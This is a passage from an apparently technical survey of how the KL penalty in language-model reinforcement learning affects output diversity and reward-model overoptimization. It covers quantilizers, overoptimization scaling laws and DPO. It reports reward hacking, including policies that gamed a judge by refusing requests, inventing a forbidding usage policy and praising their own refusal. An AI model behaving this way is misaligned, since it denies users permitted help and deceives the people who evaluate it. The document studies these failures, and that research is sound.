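The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target from the means of reaching it. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that never swears but otherwise writes as before. The target is the reference model with all swearing removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. The developer could train a policy toward that target, or sample from the reference model and discard every response that contains a swear word. So a policy may lack variety because its target is narrow, or because training missed a broad target. Much of the later dispute about the KL penalty concerns which of these has happened.

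Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is little help in choosing β. It also does not explain why reward in some experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

### How the target itself becomes narrow

Korbak and colleagues credited the KL penalty with preserving the variety of the original model. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude from the same formula that the target distribution is often narrow at the settings developers use, so a perfectly trained policy would be narrow too. They count a target as varied only if it gives every high-reward response a high probability, a demanding standard that the reference model itself may not meet.

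When rewards differ, a weak penalty concentrates the optimal policy on a few responses. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two responses are equally probable under the reference model but their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward response is more than 10⁴³ times as probable under the optimal policy. If that difference is only an error of the reward model, the error determines which response remains likely. An entropy bonus with an equally small coefficient has the same effect, because it also divides reward differences by a small number before exponentiating them.

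When responses have equal rewards, the narrowness comes from the reference model. The optimal policy keeps the reference's odds between them at every β, so in the example the first response stays ten times as probable as the fourth, even if β is lowered. If the reference gives one of several correct answers a much higher probability than the others, so does the optimal policy.

When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β decides which response wins. A better but rarer response b overtakes a at the value of β where

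r(b) − r(a) = β ( log ρ(a) − log ρ(b) ).

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this with a simulated policy that chose among 100 tokens. One region of tokens had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and another had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts the switch at β ≈ 0.13, and in the simulation it occurred between 0.15 and 0.10. Two good responses of unequal reward share the probability only when β is near the switching value for that pair, and with many responses no single β can balance every pair.

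A frequent suggestion is to turn the KL divergence around and average over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. Textbooks describe the usual direction, the reverse KL, as "mode seeking" and the other, the forward KL, as "mass covering". GX-Chen and colleagues point out that these labels describe what happens when a model is too simple to match its target. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, the reverse KL settles on one peak and the forward KL stretches across both. A flexible enough model can match the target in either direction. Subtracting a forward KL from the reward does something else, which is to change the target to

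π(y) = β ρ(y) / ( Λ − r(y) ),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. If all rewards are equal, the denominator is constant and the target is once again the reference model. If the fourth response in the example earns 1 point more, the forward version gives it 91 percent at β = 0.1, compared with 99.9 percent for the usual penalty. At β = 0.001 the forward version also reaches 99.9 percent. It concentrates more slowly as β falls, but it still concentrates. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, nevertheless argue that the choice among divergences matters in training for reasoning.

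### Changing the reward to flatten the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the reward so that all good responses are equally likely under the optimal policy. It adds three steps to ordinary training.

1. Set a threshold τ, and count every response with a reward of at least τ as good.
2. Among the good responses in the current batch, find the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
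3. Replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β( log ρ(z) − log ρ(y) ). All other responses keep their rewards.

Suppose all four responses in the example are correct and earn 1 point, and β is 0.1. With the bonuses added, their rewards are 1, 1.05, 1.12 and 1.23. The bonuses exactly offset the differences in reference probability, so the optimal policy gives each response a probability of one quarter.

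Under MARA, the total reward for a response y above the reward threshold, after subtracting the KL penalty, is r(z) + β log ρ(z) − β log π(y). This total doesn't depend on ρ(y), the response's own probability under the reference model. MARA therefore removes the reward for likelihood among these responses but keeps the reward for variety. Below the threshold, the reference model has its usual influence.

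This makes the threshold critical, because a response that passes it by exploiting an error in the reward is no longer penalized for being improbable under the reference model. Long texts pose another problem. MARA equalizes probability across wordings rather than ideas, so an answer that can be worded in a thousand ways would get a thousand times the total probability of an answer with one wording.

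In their simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave 1 point for any correctly formatted answer. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model collapsed to a single number in all but one of the runs, across several values of β and random seeds. With MARA, the model learned to give the two numbers about equally often in many runs.

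They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model, then tested it on separate creative prompts with a different reward model. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and MARA ran on top of an algorithm similar to RLOO.

| Training | Test reward | Distinct kinds of response | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
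| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA with the usual KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with the forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds, so only the forward version is clearly ahead of RLOO. Neither version recovered the semantic diversity the model had before training.

In drug design, where a model writes molecules as strings of text, the gains were small. On a task that rewarded binding strength and ease of synthesis, the established algorithm REINVENT found an average of 6,569 different molecules with a reward above 0.80, and 6,834 with MARA added. Adding MARA did not consistently make the molecules more different from one another. MARA raises the number of good responses more reliably than it broadens their range. This is consistent with its having no information about which responses resemble each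 other.

### Expected reward as the cause

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing expected reward itself drives a policy toward a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure".

Their argument concerns the path of training. They consider a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and improves by following the exact gradient of expected reward, with no sampling noise. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i, and a_i its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. They prove that the odds between two outcomes change at the rate

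d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

The policy learns more from outcomes it produces more often, so the push on each outcome is its advantage multiplied by its current probability. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong answer has 0.2. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The common one gets a push of 0.12 and the rare one gets 0.04, so the gap between their probabilities widens even though they are equally good.

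Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable, even when rewards are equal. But in their equation, if every outcome has the same reward, all advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. The probabilities of two equally good outcomes diverge only while worse outcomes still have some probability, and they diverge more slowly as the worse outcomes disappear. In practice, a policy nearly always has some bad responses left, so this condition is usually met.

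Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward for an outcome by the outcome's probability. This cancels the multiplier, so training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. An outcome with twice the reward of another appears twice as often, whereas under a weak KL penalty it would crowd out the other. The practical version, IPS-GRPO, samples a group of responses to one prompt and divides each outcome's reward by its frequency in the group.

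Sinha and colleagues tested it on puzzles with several valid solutions, such as finding every causal graph that fits a set of observations. They trained Gemma-3 4B with a KL penalty toward the original model in every condition and measured the share of valid solutions that appeared in the model's samples.

| Puzzle | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
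| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains over training that already had a KL penalty, so the penalty alone was not preserving the valid solutions. The results for molecules are harder to interpret because a weak baseline may account for part of the improvement. Sinha and colleagues report that REINVENT needed more than 5,000 reward evaluations to find 100 good molecules on a task that limited which chemical reactions were allowed. In GX-Chen and colleagues' runs on a task of the same name, REINVENT needed about 1,400.

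Inverse probability scaling also works only when outcomes repeat. A program can count how often a particular graph occurs among 16 samples. But 16 short stories will all be different strings, so each would have the same frequency and the scaling would have no effect unless something first grouped the stories by content.

### How far the accounts agree

Adding the KL penalty to the training equation connects the two explanations. The penalty replaces the reward r with r − β log(π/ρ). At π*, this quantity is the same for every response, so all advantages are zero and the policy stops drifting. Without the penalty, the drift continues until the policy has collapsed.

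When rewards differ, Sinha and colleagues are right about the source of the narrowing. In π* it comes from the factor exp(r/β), and a larger β always weakens it. When two good responses have equal rewards, the penalty keeps the odds between them the same as under the reference model. If the reference model makes one correct answer ten times as likely as another, the penalty stops that ratio from growing, which limits collapse, but it also stops the ratio from shrinking, which limits variety.

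Other proofs show that the KL penalty keeps every response possible. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to catch them. The training would be of little use if the first model kept making the same error, so they give both models a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, and prove that the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability. For the KL penalty, this follows from the formula for π*, since an exponential is never zero and a language model gives every text some probability.

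The guarantee holds but can be very weak. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum gives each response at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability. This minimum multiplier is about 37 percent at β = 1 and 0.005 percent at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, it has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. A response with nonzero probability may therefore never appear in practice, so this proof does not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues.

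A broad target does not ensure a varied policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that when correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers as β approaches zero. That target keeps all the variety the reference had among correct answers, but a real policy may be unable to represent it. The paper demonstrates the consequences with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the policy's choice of the last token can depend only on the middle one, so it cannot directly match the last token to the first.

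Such a policy can still produce correct sequences by repeating a single token. At β = 0.2 it put 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 percent on 000 alone. With still weaker penalties its entropy fell to 0.04 nats, compared with about 2.0 for the target. A policy of the same kind fitted to cover the target stayed much more varied, but only 39 percent of its sequences were correct. The first policy collapsed because a policy of this kind could not be both accurate and varied.

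In the same paper, a more flexible policy that could represent the target exactly also collapsed under weak penalties, because the steep early gain from correctness pulled it toward a few answers. This is close to the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe, and it may also explain a detail of the experiment with 1 and 2. The two answers earned equal rewards, so the optimum kept the original model's odds between them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the likelier answer under the original model, but not all did. The target cannot explain a run that ends on 2, so the path of training must have contributed.

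### Weighting likelihood and variety separately

In the KL penalty, a single coefficient sets the weight of both likelihood and entropy. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each its own. Their objective is

E_π[r(y)] + α H(π) + β E_π[log ρ(y)],

and the same algebra as before gives the optimum

π(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

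When α equals β, this is the ordinary KL penalty and the exponent on the reference probability is 1. A larger α lowers the exponent and flattens the reference distribution, while a smaller α sharpens it. With equal rewards, the results for the four responses are as follows.

| α/β | Exponent on ρ | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
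| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

As α/β approaches zero, the probability of the first response approaches one, and as α/β grows without limit, all four probabilities approach a quarter. Matching the reference is therefore one point on a scale that runs from the mode to an even spread. Raters who prefer familiar text add a likelihood term to the reward, which can move the policy along this scale unintentionally. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same family of distributions by adding an entropy bonus with weight η to the KL penalty, which makes the exponent on the reference probabilities β/(β + η).

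Slocum and colleagues were concerned with disagreement among people. Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer one answer and 20 percent prefer another, and the reference model gives both the same probability. A reward model fitted to these preferences separates the answers by ln 4, or 1.39 points. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the odds become 4¹⁰ to 1, about a million to one, and the policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999 percent of the time. With α at 1, the odds return to 4 to 1, though any preference in the reference model would still multiply them.

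According to the formula, this exaggeration comes from dividing the reward by a small coefficient rather than from the KL penalty in general, which they blame. Raising β to 1 would also remove the exaggeration, but it would tie the policy to the reference ten times as strongly. The real fault is the single coefficient, which prevents a developer from increasing variety without also giving more weight to the reference model's preferences. Separate coefficients let the developer adjust the two independently.

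The ratio α/β works like a temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the distribution at each token separately, so it can make a senseless word more likely in the middle of a good sentence. A temperature for whole responses preserves their order of probability, so a response ruined by one senseless word remains less likely than its intact version. It is hard to sample this way from a finished model, so Slocum and colleagues build the temperature into training with a method called Soft Preference Learning, which they use in a variant of DPO.

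Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public set of preference data and generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a token temperature of 1.4, the names varied more, but the text began to fill with non-words. With α/β at 2, the names and plots varied and the text degraded much less. They compared the methods on nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine, and beat every sampling method they tried, including nucleus sampling, on six.

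More variety also helped on hard problems that allow repeated attempts. Slocum and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from two mathematics collections and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard part of the school-level collection GSM8K, the new method beat DPO by 10 percent and DPO with a raised temperature by 4 percent. The more varied models did worse with a single attempt, so a policy that concentrates on its best guess is better for a user who will read only one answer.

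DPO made the model overconfident on multiple-choice questions, meaning it assigned its answers higher probabilities than their actual accuracy justified. Raising α/β during training restored calibration with similar accuracy, and in some settings calibration was better than before DPO.

Quality still fell at high settings, and the best results came at values of α well below 1, the value at which the policy would match the raters' divisions exactly. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data is one reason. Raters disagreed on 37 percent of the comparisons in the preference data, and much of that disagreement was probably error. Exaggerating the majority's preference removes such errors, as taking a vote would, but it also removes the minority's answer when the disagreement reflects real differences in taste or opinion.

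## How well the penalty limits reward hacking

The KL penalty is meant both to preserve variety and to stop a policy from exploiting errors in its reward model. The case for the second purpose rests on the source of the reward model's training data. In the standard method, people mostly compare responses written by the fine-tuned model that then serves as the reference, so the reward model learns mostly from texts like the reference model's.

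When reinforcement learning starts, the policy still writes text similar to the reward model's training data, so the reward model's scores are about as reliable as they were in testing. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) points out that as training changes what the policy writes, it also changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

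A policy that stays near the reference should therefore encounter fewer of the reward model's errors. This argument assumes that those errors are worse far from the reference and that KL divergence is a good measure of how far away the policy is.

### A guarantee from quantilization

The simplest guarantee of this kind comes from the *quantilizer* and does not involve KL divergence. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016) for AI systems whose stated goal omits things their operators care about. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. It samples from the best tenth when q = 0.1, imitates the base distribution when q = 1, and becomes an ordinary maximizer as q approaches zero.

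A quantilizer restricts the choice to the top fraction q of actions, which raises the probability of each remaining action by a factor of 1/q. It can therefore cause at most 1/q times as much harm on average as the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives this factor as 10 for the top 10 percent and 100 for the top 1 percent.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a reference model's responses is harmful in a way that the reward model misses. In the worst case, the reward model ranks all of these responses at the top, so they make up one in 100 of the best tenth and one in 10 of the best hundredth. If the quantilizer samples from the best thousandth, every response could be harmful, and the bound gives no protection. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, and no other rule that meets the same bound for every possible harm achieves a higher expected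 utility.

In a later post, *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor connected the guarantee to errors in the goal. Suppose a reward model overestimates quality by 0.02 points on average over the reference model's responses. The average overestimate is then at most 0.2 points among the highest-scoring tenth of responses, and at most 2 points among the highest-scoring hundredth. Taylor showed that if all we know is that the average error over the base distribution is small, and the true utility is otherwise as unfavourable as possible, the most cautious choice is a quantilizer for some q.

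The guarantee depends on the base distribution being fairly safe. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often turn out very good or very bad, or when they choose repeatedly. An agent that picks from the top tenth ten times in a row can make a particular harmful sequence ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. For a language model, the strength of the guarantee therefore depends on whether the selection applies to whole responses or to single tokens.

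A quantilizer also has a known KL divergence from its base distribution. Every response it can produce has a log-ratio of log(1/q), so the divergence is 2.3 nats at q = 0.1 and 4.6 nats at q = 0.01. However, another policy with the same divergence may not have the same guarantee, because KL divergence limits the average log-ratio, not the largest one. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response once in a million samples. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives it at most once in 10,000. Another policy with a divergence of 4.6 nats could give it 38 percent of the time.

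If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β makes no response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model. This limit is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so it offers little protection at common settings. Experiments are needed to measure how much the penalty helps in practice.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the foundational measurement of *overoptimization*, which means optimizing a proxy reward past the point where true quality peaks. Measuring it with people would take a very large number of human judgments, so the researchers used a model instead. They treated the score from the InstructGPT project's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality, and this score is called the *gold reward*.

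The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a fine-tuned GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores. They rescaled the gold scores to start at zero and have a variance of 1.

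They optimized using reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs, and using *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged and makes no response more than n times as likely, so it resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

Its divergence from the original policy has a simple formula,

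KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If a fraction u of all possible responses have a lower proxy reward than a given response, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. The log of this multiplier is log n + (n − 1) log u. Over the selected responses, log u averages −1/n, so the log of the multiplier averages log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

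In both methods, proxy reward kept rising while gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves for gold reward were

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The constant a governs the early gain and b the later damage. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. Gold reward then peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The peak is one standard deviation above the starting point. At 16 nats the whole gain would be gone, but reaching that divergence would take about 24 million samples.

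Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, rather than only fitting data they already had. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

Larger proxies led to less overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* hardly changed with the proxy's size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not. Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started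 better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

The results vary a lot around the averages. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy selected these answers.

| Samples | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
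| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge. It makes mistakes too, but the experiment cannot measure them because the gold score is the truth by definition.

### Why gold reward turns down

A noisy proxy reward overstates the quality of the responses it selects, even if the policy produces only familiar kinds of responses. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent random noise, and the gold reward and the noise vary equally across responses. A response chosen for a proxy reward 2 points above average then has a gold reward only 1 point above average, on average, because noise accounts for half of its lead. Under Gao and colleagues' assumptions, which include normally distributed quality, stronger selection still raises the gold reward, but by less than it raises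 the proxy reward. This kind of noise can explain a gap between the two rewards but not a fall in gold reward.

They attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the range the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that length is good. A policy optimized against it improves for a while, then writes answers far longer than any in the comparisons, where extra length no longer makes them better. The researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

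This and the finding that larger proxies had a smaller b both fit the argument for staying near the reference. But the evidence is indirect, because Gao and colleagues inferred the cause from the shape of the curves and did not measure how the proxy's errors changed with distance. Noise with a heavier tail than they assumed could also break the link between proxy and gold reward.

### A penalty that acted like early stopping

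Gao and colleagues tested whether penalizing KL divergence from the reference model limits reward hacking. They used a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each and varied only the strength of the penalty. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. Suppose an unpenalized run passes through 20 nats on its way to 100, while a penalized run settles at 20. Both have the same gold reward at 20 nats, so stopping the unpenalized run there would have worked as well as the penalty.

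The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given divergence. This is expected in theory, because no policy with the same divergence can earn more proxy reward than the best policy under a KL penalty. The gold reward did not increase, so the gap between the two scores was larger with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

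This result counts against the standard account because it gives the penalty no advantage over stopping training at the right time. However, Gao and colleagues tested only one combination of model sizes, and they warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the growth of KL divergence even without an explicit penalty. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

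The penalty can be useful even if it is only a form of early stopping. Without it, the divergence in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run stopped somewhat late could have diverged much too far. With a strong penalty, the divergence levelled off, which makes the exact stopping time less important. But choosing β well, like choosing when to stop, still requires knowing roughly where true quality peaks.

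### Why nats do not measure optimization across methods

The experiments also show that KL divergence is a limited measure of optimization. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the peak in gold reward, and also to pass it. A KL divergence of 10 nats is therefore a lot of optimization for best-of-n, which needs 60,000 samples per prompt to reach it, but may be a modest amount for PPO.

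Best-of-n diverges from the reference model only by selecting for proxy reward. Training also changes the policy in ways unrelated to the reward, and the KL divergence includes these changes too. Suppose a policy learns to begin every answer with a harmless word that the reference model uses 1 percent of the time. This adds 4.6 nats of divergence, as much as choosing from the best hundredth of all responses, without making the answers better or worse. Gao and colleagues note that, conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

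The methods' curves looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first but reached a higher peak gold reward. Within a single method, gold reward still followed a regular curve against KL divergence and peaked at a consistent point. A developer can therefore use KL divergence to compare two PPO runs with similar settings, but a safe KL budget found for one method does not carry over to another.

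### How large a budget the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They ask how large a KL budget K makes sense when the proxy was trained on M comparisons.

Their theory uses a simplified world. Each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently of the others. Each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. The reference policy picks among the relevant responses without regard to reward, and the trained policy can use the comparisons. The average gain over the reference then obeys

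gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The proof bounds the gain twice, and the smaller bound applies.

1. *The budget.* Under the reference policy, the reward of the chosen response is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. To earn more, the trained policy has to move probability toward the upper tail, where there are few responses. A standard inequality between KL divergence and averages shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. The value of t that makes this smallest gives σ√(2K).
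2. *The data.* M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no gain on average. At best, the policy finds the highest reward among the 2pM responses it has information about. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

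If 1 percent of responses are relevant to a prompt and there are 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7 and the gain cannot exceed 4.2 standard deviations, however large the KL budget. Ten times as many comparisons raise the logarithm to 11.0 and the limit to 4.7 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons achieves a gain within a constant factor of the bound. Their construction compares every pair within a small group of responses, which reveals the group's full ranking.

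Under the resulting rule, the KL budget grows in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget gives up improvement that the data could support, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Since nobody knows p for real prompts, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting the first one. For example, a team that collects ten times as many comparisons can raise its budget by about 2.3 nats.

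The theory explains why quality stops improving but not why it falls. Its proxy is the best estimate that the comparisons allow, so the policy's expected gold reward always equals its expected proxy reward. Under this assumption, a budget beyond log(pM) brings no further gain but does no harm. In real training, the harm comes from reward models that give confident scores to responses they have no information about.

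Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

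The peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxies, the predicted curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation between peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve in √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the predicted curve. For the larger proxies, the predicted curve fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the fits were slightly looser and this advantage disappeared. There is therefore strong evidence that the peak grows slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root.

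They also replaced best-of-n with a weighting of the 8,192 samples by the exponential of their proxy reward, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty, and got nearly the same results. However, they did not train any policy, and a model rather than people provided the labels. Since reinforcement learning also increases KL divergence through changes unrelated to reward, its best KL budget may be larger than that of best-of-n.

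*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) supports the idea of an intermediate optimum. It studies a softer version of best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring sample but not always the highest. In this analysis, always picking the highest is best if the proxy is accurate, but an intermediate selection strength is better if the proxy makes errors, because it balances the gain from selection against the harm from those errors.

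### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in direct preference methods such as DPO, even though they have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" describes training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants called IPO and SLiC. The experiments covered seven values of β, the strength of the KL penalty, for each method. GPT-4 judged how often a model's summary was better than the human-written one. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. When the penalty was weak, the win rate often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through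 the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once. IPO kept the divergence lower and overoptimized less, especially with the largest model.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with win rates in place of gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so these results are not enough to choose between the two.

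The cause lies in what the training objective leaves open. For each pair, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β log[ π(winner)/ρ(winner) ] − β log[ π(loser)/ρ(loser) ] ),

where σ is now the logistic function. Only the difference between the two log-ratios counts. If the policy halves the probability of both responses, the loss stays the same, and the freed probability can go to any other response, including one that nobody has ever rated.

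Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has seen the third. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too, however small that probability is. So a policy that splits its answers evenly between the first two can have the same loss as one that almost always gives the third. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to responses that were not in the data.

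The DPO loss compares the policy with the reference model only on the responses in the data. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning applies to whatever the policy writes, so it would reflect a shift toward a response outside the data. DPO's β controls divergence from the reference model less directly, although a larger value did reduce the divergence in the experiments.

A tight budget did not prevent every kind of exploitation. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a response predicted its log-ratio. The relationship was stronger in smaller models and, at every size, under tighter budgets. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight budget relies more on simple features. Correcting for length changed the curve, but quality still fell.

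### What the penalty buys

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had also not seen the KL penalty improve performance, so they left it out by default in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They repeated the earlier design with a much stronger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, training smaller models to imitate its scores and then training policies against those models with GRPO. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, the policies' training reward rose while the gold judge's scores eventually fell.

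Their experiments also show that a policy can raise its gold score by reward hacking, a weakness of the gold-judge design. Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring earned very high gold scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. The same trick fooled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark.

*ARMOR* (2026) reports that a penalty can fail even when the reference is the best model found so far. With β at 0.1, continued training improved the model briefly before it became unstable. The paper's explanation is that a policy can collapse onto a shortcut with little penalty if the reference model already uses it. If the reference takes a shortcut a tenth of the time, a policy that always takes it has a divergence of only 2.3 nats. At β = 1, the penalty discouraged all changes, including good ones.

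The size of the penalty on an exploit thus depends on how improbable the exploit is under the reference model. The repeated "These These These" that Ziegler and colleagues obtained without a penalty is extremely improbable as ordinary prose, so it would receive a large penalty, while a somewhat longer or more flattering answer would receive a small one. The benefit is clearest where the reward model's errors would otherwise lead to gibberish, and smallest where they favour something the reference model often does anyway.

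Other methods try to improve the objective itself. Wang and colleagues accept that keeping a policy near its reference can be useful, but object that it also suppresses valuable improvement and distracts from the question of which objective to optimize. They instead add a bonus that prepares the policy for plausible errors in the reward. Their method's gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Replacing the reference during training can also do better than weakening the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

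Fresh preference data may help more than either. Gao and colleagues calculate from their formula that splitting the same distance d into k equal stages, and retraining the reward model for each, adds b·d·log k to the gold reward. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gold reward in a single stage peaks at 0.9, at about 20 nats. Four stages covering the same total distance would reach 2.1. This assumes that the constants stay the same and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

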